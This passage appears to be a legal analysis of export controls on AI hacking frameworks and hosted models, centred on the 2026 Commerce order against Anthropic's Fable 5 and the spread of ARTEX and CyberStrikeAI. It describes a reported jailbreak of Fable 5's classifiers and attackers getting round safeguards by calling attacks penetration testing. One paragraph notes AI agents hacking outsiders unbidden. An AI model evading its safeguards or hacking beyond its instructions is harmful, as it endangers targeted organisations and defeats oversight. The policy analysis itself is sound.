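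China also has a counterpart to the American de minimis and foreign-direct-product rules. Its 2024 regulation on dual-use items lets the commerce ministry extend controls to foreign products that contain specified Chinese items or are made with specified Chinese technology, and to transfers of the Chinese items between foreign countries. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* notes that the ministry "may" impose these requirements, so they do not apply automatically as the American rules do. This system is separate from the technology catalogue, and the October draft does not use it.

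### The regimes compared

| | United States | EU | Great Britain | China (October 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is posting code online an export? | Not ordinarily, except for some encryption software | Yes | Yes | Unclear for a first release |
| Effect of being public | Outside the EAR | Off the list | Off the list | Outside the proposed controls |
| What could still apply to public code | Limits on "U.S. persons"; sanctions | Controls on unlisted items, such as Article 5 | Controls on weapons-related and some military uses | Registration, if the ministry requires it by notice |
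| Does control follow a copy abroad? | Yes | Not generally | Not generally | Only if the ministry applies its separate dual-use rules |

### Four versions of the test repository

In the original example, all the jurisdictional links lead to the United States. Publishing the code removes the links based on the software itself, but the maintainer is still a U.S. person and so faces limits on helping military intelligence and sanctioned users. Those limits would still apply if the maintainer moved to Lisbon. EU law would then also apply to any code the maintainer sent out of Portugal, though the General Software Note would exempt whatever was public.

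A French author with no personal connection to the United States can still come under US export rules by using GitHub, which an American company runs. If the servers holding a private repository are in the United States, the repository is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations because of its location. Uploading a private exploit module there would also be an export from the EU, which needs its own authorisation or must be covered by a general one. If a colleague in Shanghai then downloaded the module, both French and US authorities could regard the download as an export to China.

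It is unclear whom Washington would hold responsible. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* quotes BIS's definition of an exporter as a person "in the United States" with authority to control the sending of items abroad. The French author is not in the United States, and GitHub does not choose the recipients. Publishing the module resolves the American export control problem, apart from the special conditions for encryption. Moving a private copy to a French server would also remove American jurisdiction based on the copy's location, provided the module contained no controlled American code.

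Suppose an American, a German, a Briton, an Indian and a Chinese developer each write about a fifth of the framework. BIS does not explain in Part 734 how to decide the program's origin. One could treat the whole program as American because it contains American work, or as foreign software containing American software, in which case the 10% and 25% levels apply. An American fifth would fall between those levels, but the share is calculated from prices, and five volunteers have no prices to use.

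It doesn't matter whose law applies while the five developers work in public, but it does once they set up a private channel, for example to develop an exploit for a flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed. The Wassenaar entries do not control sending a finished exploit. But if the American shares private source code for the module that writes exploits, each message sending it to a colleague abroad is an export. Licence Exception ACE would normally cover private individuals in Germany, Britain and India, but the Chinese developer is in a Group D:1 country and would normally need a licence. If the module is about to be released, the American could argue that the exchange is a submission to co-authors, which BIS counts as publication. The German and the Briton would have to find a comparable argument in their own law. Under the draft, the Chinese developer would have to consider whether sending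 code to the other four was an export of prohibited technology.

**A Chinese author and an American fork.** A developer in Shenzhen posts the framework, and an American company copies it. If the developer posted it before the catalogue changes, the Chinese exclusion for public technology should protect the release. After the changes, posting it might have broken Chinese law. That would not affect the company's position under the EAR, because BIS's definition of "published" depends on whether the public can get the code and pass it on, not on whether the author's government approved.

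The company then improves the exploit module and keeps the result private. Like any private American fork, the new version is subject to the EAR, and it probably falls under 4D004. To send its improvements privately to the author in Shenzhen, the company will normally need an American licence, even though the author wrote most of the code. It would not need a licence to post the same improvements on the project's public page.

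### Two claims on one copy, and none

More than one country's law can apply to a private copy. A German subsidiary that holds its American parent's private exploit module needs an EU authorisation to send it to Shanghai, because the module is leaving Germany, and an American one, because the software is American. If the two governments disagree, the company has to obey the stricter rule, but it cannot comply with both when one government orders what the other forbids. China has a regulation against improper foreign jurisdiction for such conflicts. In August 2026 its justice ministry applied that regulation to the EU's cross-border subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). A Chinese developer might face the same conflict if American officials asked for the names of a project's users.

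The United States could claim jurisdiction over the public test repository because the code originated there, the EU because a German contributor uploaded to it, and China because a Chinese contributor worked on it. Each has chosen not to require an export license for software of this kind once it is public, but any of them could reverse that choice without changing the others' rules. If BIS brought posted agent frameworks back under the EAR, an American could no longer post one freely, while the German contributor could still post the same files under EU law. American law might treat the German's copy as American software if it contained American work, but Germany would not enforce the American rule.

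Some private tools also fall under no country's export controls. Suppose a developer working alone in a country that does not control intrusion tools writes an agent framework using only published code, stores it on a local server, and sells it to a buyer in a neighbouring state. The sale has no American, European or Chinese link unless a restricted American tool or a U.S. person was involved. A developer in a strict jurisdiction can avoid some export controls without moving by selling attacks as a service from a server at home. The tool never leaves the country, so under BIS's guidance the sale is not an export, and its legality depends on hacking law and on who the customers are.

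## Control without a list entry

Under BIS guidance for penetration testers, a company that runs a hacking tool on its own American server does not export the tool, even if the client is abroad. The Commerce Department took a much wider view of exports in June 2026, when it told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models over the internet. Neither model was on the Commerce Control List, and Commerce imposed the requirement in a letter to the company without issuing a public rule.

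### How BIS controls an unlisted item

The EAR's controls on prohibited users and uses, in Part 744, apply even to unlisted items. Section 744.22, for example, requires a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so even an ordinary laptop can need one. But the exporter normally has to know about the prohibited user or use, and someone who posts software for anonymous download usually doesn't.

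In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, and from then on the company cannot plead ignorance. The letter takes effect at once, without a proposed rule or a comment period, and the government does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Nvidia received them as recently as 2025.

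Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of ECRA, Commerce can control emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and subsection (b)(1) allows it to start with interim controls. BIS also has a holding category on the control list, ECCN 0Y521, for items that have no permanent entry yet. An entry there would be public and apply to every developer, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it.

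These powers still depend on BIS's jurisdiction. Section 744.22(b), which authorises letters about military-intelligence risks, covers any item "subject to the EAR", a category that excludes published software.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

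Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

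The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* lists the US National Security Agency among the users affected.

Lutnick cited § 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model as an export. Even the abandoned list entry for closed models, 4E091, had covered only their weights.

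### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a day before the letter. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but it also sells competing AI services.

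David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the jailbreak as giving the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear technical standards.

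Anthropic acknowledged in its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

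These tests are the best public evidence about the jailbreak, and they weaken the case for the order. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same exploit from eight other models, blocking its access to Fable would deny it very little. The government's best reply is that the jailbreak suggested the safeguards were weak, which was dangerous because Anthropic itself had described the model as exceptionally good at hacking. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus similarly said that Anthropic had written the legal case against itself by advertising how dangerous its product was. But a suspicion that worse jailbreaks exist is a weaker basis for the order than a demonstration of one, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

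The politics make the government's motive hard to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. A list entry would have applied to those models too, and anyone could have checked whether Commerce was treating developers alike.

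### Partial restoration and the end of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the public version was still unavailable.

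Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

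Commerce had therefore obtained, within three weeks and without a hearing, commitments that no regulation required. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for government review of new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer doubts that such reviews are really voluntary when an export control may follow. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

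### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Legion had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It addressed both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in case the government fell back on the sanctions power, and argued that the latter's exemption for informational materials protected Fable. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential argument, because the doctrine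 was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down tariffs imposed under emergency powers.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, quotes one of its lawyers in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* as saying that every business building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

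Legion might have struggled to win even if the case had continued. ECRA excludes Commerce's decisions from ordinary judicial review, so Legion would have had to rely on constitutional claims or show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers. The order's short duration was also an obstacle, and the government can cite the same authorities in another letter.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

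When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, the request goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model stays on the servers. Lutnick's letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and the "release" of a model to a foreign national. It is not obvious that the exchange with the lawyer counts as either.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that using Fable is not a release. In its 2016 rule, BIS said that a release has to reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. BIS has usually treated a release as the transfer of something like source code, and someone using Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on and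 that were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

The government's legal case is strongest for the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), since they are the technology itself. According to the Harvard essay, too, an employee who works directly with weights probably receives a release. If that employee is French, Anthropic may well need permission when Commerce demands it. But a control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to repair the safeguards. It would not affect customers, who never receive the weights.

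To cover customers, the government could argue that access to a model is a slow form of release, because a rival laboratory can use that access for distillation. The laboratory sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the first model's ability without copying its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this.

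The essay answers with a comparison to object code. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source with a lot of effort, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laborious extraction through distillation should not be enough either. The comparison works only for people inside the United States, however, because sending controlled object code to Toronto is an ordinary export even if nobody can reverse-engineer it.

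A more general objection is that distillation requires a large number of queries. The risk of distillation could justify requiring a licence for accounts that send millions of questions, or for companies that Commerce suspects of copying models, but it does not show that a Canadian paralegal who asks a dozen questions a day has received the model.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that the answers themselves are the export. ECRA defines technology to include information necessary for the development, production or use of other items. An answer that taught a foreign user how to build an exploit could fit that definition, and its release would not be in dispute because it plainly reaches the user. The control list has a matching entry, 4E001.c, for technology used to develop intrusion software.

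This theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. He named the two models but did not identify a category of answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone develop. The Harvard essay adds that answers a model has not yet written are a clear example of merely potential access. Under BIS's guidance, the intrusion-software entries do not cover finished exploits, so the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report would be unlisted, while a good explanation of how to write it might be listed. A letter can also restrict unlisted items, but it would have to identify them.

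Rozenshtein notes that a blanket ban needs a further argument, because there is no controlled export to prevent if Anthropic's filters reliably stop dangerous answers. If the filters fail, the government can argue that it has to cut off all access as a precaution. The legality of the ban would then depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The essay, written after the letter's text became available, called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". A court applying their arguments would probably uphold a control on the weights and might uphold one on specified answers. To uphold a control on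 access itself, the court would need to depart from more than 15 years of BIS practice.

### Problems with the cited authorities

Even if access is an export, the order needed a valid ground. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order also covered Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that ground to impose a worldwide requirement. The government would argue that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian unit can open an account through a front company in London. The same is true of almost any online service, so accepting this argument would let Commerce use a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to stop almost any American online service from serving any foreigner.

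The emerging-technology provision has no such country limit, but 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(2)(B) requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed that process. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If Commerce must complete the process before imposing a control, an overnight letter could hardly have satisfied that requirement. Commerce could answer that an interim control is useless unless it can come first. That reading would let the department control any new technology privately, even if the public process never followed.

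The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software, because the models were so widely available. This looks like the essay's weakest point, because hundreds of millions of people could use Anthropic's model but none of them could download it or pass it on.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia, so sanctions can cover access to a service. But they exempt informational materials and have no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology was aimed at foreign products entering the United States, and it also requires the government to determine who the foreign adversaries are.

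### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would settle part of the argument by extending ECRA to a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection, including the internet. Foreign entities would need a licence from BIS to use controlled items through a cloud service or similar system, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate sent it to its banking committee, the latest step recorded in PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

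Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence against the June order, since the House would be unlikely to vote for a power that BIS already had. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a court would give limited weight to a bill that only one chamber has approved. BIS's old advisory opinions are better evidence because they record what the agency thought its rules meant.

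The bill would let Commerce regulate access, but Commerce would still need an item within US jurisdiction and a reason to control it, so not every such order would be lawful. The bill would make more difference to a company that hosts a private fork of the test repository and sells logins to foreign clients. Present guidance treats this as a service, but under the bill the clients' use of the exploit module could need a licence. The company could still run its own tests from Ohio and send clients a report.

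BIS has restricted remote access to computing power by regulating hardware. A January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register made some exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. A chip that leaves the country is plainly an export, so BIS can attach conditions to its later use. The November rule that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule went further, adding controls on the remote use of advanced chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes that rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had by then left his post as Nvidia's chief executive. Both rules concern the machines that run models, and neither resolves whether a conversation with a model on an American server is an export.

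### A letter before the code is public

The test repository raises a different problem because its maintainer distributes the code itself. Suppose BIS learns that the maintainer has finished a much better exploit module and plans to post it next week. BIS writes to the maintainer that any export of the module now needs a licence because of the risk that foreign military intelligence will use it.

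The module is private and in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR. BIS would not have to show that 4D004 describes it, which avoids the dispute about whether it is "specially designed". The letter could validly stop the maintainer from emailing the code to a tester in Shanghai or showing the source to a foreign colleague. In this respect BIS's case would be stronger than the one against Anthropic, because the recipient would get the item itself.

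Stopping the public release is harder. Since 2016, BIS has held that people do not need a licence to make their work public. To forbid the upload, BIS would have to either abandon that position for one person in a private letter or first amend the definition of "published".

The First Amendment objection would also be strongest here. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* at least applied to everyone and came with a procedure, though a poor one. A letter ordering one named author not to publish, without criteria, a deadline or access to a court, would be the plainest form of prior restraint. Rasser's proposed alternative for AI models would avoid most of these defects. He wants Congress to create an emergency power with a 72-hour review, a temporary order, and a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the government missed its deadlines, and a court could review it.

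The letter might still work in practice. The State Department's 2013 letter to Cody Wilson kept his gun files off his website for five years, although no court upheld the restriction in a final judgment. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, complied with a doubtful order the same evening and did not sue. A volunteer who risked 20 years in prison over a hobby project would probably comply too. Because the government keeps such letters private, other developers might never learn why the module did not appear.

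BIS would have to hear about the module in time, though, and open-source developers seldom announce releases to the government. The maintainer may also post each change publicly as it is written, so there is never a finished private version for a letter to stop.

### A letter after posting

Once the maintainer has posted the module, § 744.22(b) no longer covers the public copy or any identical copy, because these are not subject to the EAR. Unless BIS first changed the exclusion, a letter requiring a licence for further downloads would have no legal effect, however dangerous the code turned out to be.

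BIS could still send a letter about any code that remained private, such as an unreleased version or a company's improved fork. It could also warn the maintainer about a particular user, which might matter more. The separate limits on what "U.S. persons" may do for foreign military intelligence apply even to public software, and a maintainer who had been warned could hardly claim not to know who was asking for help. The warning would restrict the maintainer's support for that user, but the public could still download the code.

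### A letter to the model's developer

The June order showed that a hosted model can be shut off by letter within hours. A framework such as T3MP3ST, which directs whatever coding assistant the user has installed, would have lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, along with all other software that used the model. Nobody would have needed to change the repository or find its author or users.

The effect on attackers would have been small. Users can point a framework at another model, as *Let It Hack* did, and according to Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could have reproduced what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable. Legitimate security testers would have had to make the same switch. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov/FCW that the controls restricted only the organisations that needed to test their own systems. This was an overstatement,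 because foreign attackers lost Fable too, but attackers can move to a Chinese model at short notice more easily than a regulated bank can.

The order would have been more useful if one company's model had been far ahead of all the others. Hosted models do remain some months ahead of open ones, so a letter could deny foreign attackers that lead for a while. To enforce the letter, Commerce would have to win the argument about access, unless the company preferred to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

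The test repository's script downloads open weights, so it does not depend on a hosted model. A letter about those weights would have to reach their developer before release, while they were still private and subject to the EAR. Commerce would then avoid the dispute over access, since anyone who downloads weights receives the whole model. The developer's free speech claim would also be weaker than the maintainer's. But BIS would again be forbidding a publication that its own rules leave outside its jurisdiction, and it could write only to developers under its authority. If the script fetched weights that a company in China had trained and released, nobody in the United States could apply for the licence.

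## What control can reach once the code is public

An export-control letter cannot retrieve code that strangers have already downloaded, and usually the author cannot either. In autumn 2026, the owners of two popular hacking frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, removed them from GitHub after attackers had used them against real organisations, but copies of both stayed online.

### The withdrawal of ARTEX

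A Chinese developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 under the AGPL-3.0 licence. Like T3MP3ST, it has no model of its own and directs whichever one the user connects. Attackers were using it by August. On 8 October the developer took the repository down and posted a statement. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the developer denied any connection with the attacks, said that ARTEX was for learning and authorised testing, and announced that it would become closed source.

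The licence had already given every recipient the right to pass the code on. Any GitHub user can also fork a public project with one click, and the fork stays up when the owner deletes the original. Five weeks after the withdrawal, the FBI warned in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that forks, archived copies and a paid edition were still circulating. ReversingLabs, a software security company, examined 184 compiled samples and sorted them into 11 families of forks, some of them renamed. Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub on 23 November, as Cox (2026) reported in *I’m not going to remove the repository*, whose headline quotes a refusal to take it down.

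The best evidence of how widely ARTEX has spread comes from its publicly visible control panels. Censys, an internet-scanning company, had found more than 1,600 by early November. A later count, which ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises, found 8,427 in data from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the author withdrew the software, so the withdrawal clearly did not stop it from spreading. The withdrawal may have slowed the spread, but nobody knows how many panels there would have been otherwise. Neither figure is a count of attackers, since researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX and panels behind a firewall are not counted.

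The withdrawal also left users without an official copy. On 6 November the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that a ready-made ARTEX package on the software registry Docker Hub contained a backdoor. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November. The alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

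### The end of open CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued the open version about two months later. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), according to The Hacker News. ThreatBook said the removal from GitHub was permanent and told users to question the safety of any forks. Earlier in November, the security company Kaspersky had described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI and went on to take over whole networks.

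ThreatBook had more to lose than an anonymous author because it sells security products under its own name. It could remove its pages, but it had no power over the forks, whose owners had copied the code lawfully.

### Public frameworks in real attacks

The FBI's alert lists ten targeted industries, including finance, government, energy and healthcare. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

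The alert first said that an attack on a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management company, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers. The version that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later says that the attack led to attempted sign-ins at those customers, which is much less serious.

On 16 November Google published its quarterly report on the misuse of AI, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It describes a system, which Google's analysts named exploit_agent, that compared widely used software before and after each security patch, worked out what the patch fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it. Google believes this was the first operation to run from start to finish without a person involved. Two months before this report, Google had said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks outside the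 laboratory. The operators wrote notes in Russian and mostly targeted French media, entertainment and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

Google also found attackers using two public frameworks. One intruder used CAIRN against a target in the American aerospace sector, and another ran a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations in Asia for weaknesses. According to Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, these tools automate separate steps of an intrusion. Neither Otto nor Riley describes exploit_agent, the most autonomous system in Google's report, as a public project. If its operators built it privately, controls on publishing frameworks would not have stopped them, although they may have learned from public code.

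The American government widened its warning on 5 December, when the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) treated ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It also reported campaigns since October against government and law enforcement. According to ThreatRoundup, people still pick the targets and supervise the runs in the attacks the FBI describes.

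### Code hosts

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. The same reasoning applies to agent code. An attacker who already has the code still needs a source of updates, a model, and a computer to run it on, and each may come from a company that a government can identify.

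GitHub is the most obvious chokepoint because it hosts so many projects. It can remove any project under its own terms of service. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields hosts from most civil claims over what users post and over good-faith removals, but not from federal criminal law.

In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's working exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. After security researchers objected, GitHub adopted a policy in June that expressly allows dual-use tools, including exploits. The policy forbids people to use the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as delivering malware to victims from a GitHub page. If abuse of a dual-use project is very widespread, GitHub may require a login to see it or, as a last resort, remove it.

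A framework that people download and run elsewhere does not break the main rule. The exception for widespread abuse fits ARTEX better, but copies were still on GitHub ten days after the FBI's first alert. A login requirement would give investigators a record of who downloaded a copy, and it probably would not bring the code back under the EAR.

US officials can ask GitHub to remove a project but cannot threaten it into doing so. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A legally binding removal order would need a statute, and the statute would have to survive the First Amendment objections raised in the encryption and DVD cases. The EU has more leverage over hosts, because under its Digital Services Act a host that knows of illegal content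 and does not act promptly can lose its protection from liability. This applies only to illegal content, and a tool for authorised testing is generally legal.

Unlike an author, a host can remove a project and all its known forks together. It can also search for identical files under other names. Small changes to the files defeat that search, and a determined distributor can move to a host in another country or to a private server. Removal would therefore mainly affect casual users, including both unskilled attackers and students.

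### Hosted models

If a framework uses a model on a company's servers, that company can see an attack in progress when nobody else can, and it can close the account. It usually does so under its terms of use, which requires no government action. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that a government can also try to cut off a hosted model by letter, on doubtful legal grounds.

Attackers have two ways around this. The first is to use a model with weaker safeguards. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable, cheap and had no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. An American order would not bind DeepSeek's own service in China.

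Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Amazon's security staff traced a group that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then used the stolen keys to cover the AI costs of the next round of theft, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Checking each new customer's identity would not catch this, because the account belongs to an honest customer. The provider would have to notice a change in how the account was being used.

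Stricter safeguards also affect defenders. Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx complained in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* that one OpenAI security tool would scan local files but not files on sites like GitHub, where his customers keep their code.

Even so, this chokepoint shows a company more about what users are doing than any other. Its main limit is that it covers only attackers who want the best hosted models enough to accept the scrutiny.

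### Distributors of open weights

An attacker who runs a model on their own computer has to get its weights first, often from a large distribution site such as Hugging Face, an American company. The files are large, and only a few open models at any time are good enough for serious hacking, so a regulator would have far fewer items to watch than on GitHub.

American export law provides almost no basis for acting, because weights that anyone can download and pass on count as published. The EU's AI Act reaches further, but it puts the duties on developers. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk even if it releases the weights, and the European Commission can order the model withdrawn from the market. A withdrawal order would stop distribution in Europe but would not delete existing copies.

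A duty on distributors could be more useful if it applied before a model's release. For example, a distributor might have to confirm that someone had tested a very capable new model for hacking ability before hosting its weights. Such a rule would not affect models already in circulation, including the ones attackers use now, and a Chinese developer could publish on a Chinese site instead. It would also burden much work that has nothing to do with hacking.

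### Computing power

Export controls are on their firmest legal footing with chips. Chips are physical, only a few companies make the best ones, and BIS can restrict their sale and, under its recent rules, some remote use of them.

Agent code is hard to restrict through chip controls because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. *Let It Hack* ran its framework and models on local machines. Chip controls may affect which countries can train a strong open model two years from now, but they do little about a model that already exists.

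Attackers can also take computing power from their victims. SecurityBrief US reported a case, described by Google in September, in which an intruder entered an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested a larger GPU quota. Google disabled accounts connected with several such campaigns. Cloud companies can watch for sudden requests like this, and they have a commercial reason to, because customers dispute the bills. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but, as with hosted models, identity checks are weak against stolen accounts.

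### Criminal law on using and supplying hacking tools

Criminal law applies to what people do with the code, so it does not depend on controlling who can get it. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits knowingly or intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A person who uses ARTEX to break into a bank's computers commits the offence in much the same way as one who types the commands.

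The statute fits less well when an agent goes somewhere its user did not send it, because prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not bring a charge under the present law over cases where an AI company's own agents hacked outsiders without being told to. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, replied that after several such incidents a company can hardly claim not to have known the risk. Sokhansanj, in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026), also thinks Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

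The same question would arise if a security tester's copy of the test repository moved from the client's network onto a supplier's. The tester would probably escape conviction the first time, but would be in a weaker position after ignoring a warning in the project's documentation.

For most attacks with public frameworks, intent is easy to prove and the attacker is hard to find or arrest. Prosecuting the supplier may look easier. Countries differ considerably on what a supplier has to know:

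| | Offence | What the supplier must know or intend | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Aiding and abetting a hacking offence | Must intend to help the crime succeed | Same as for the hacker |
| United Kingdom | Supplying an article for computer misuse | Must intend criminal use, or believe it likely | 2 years |
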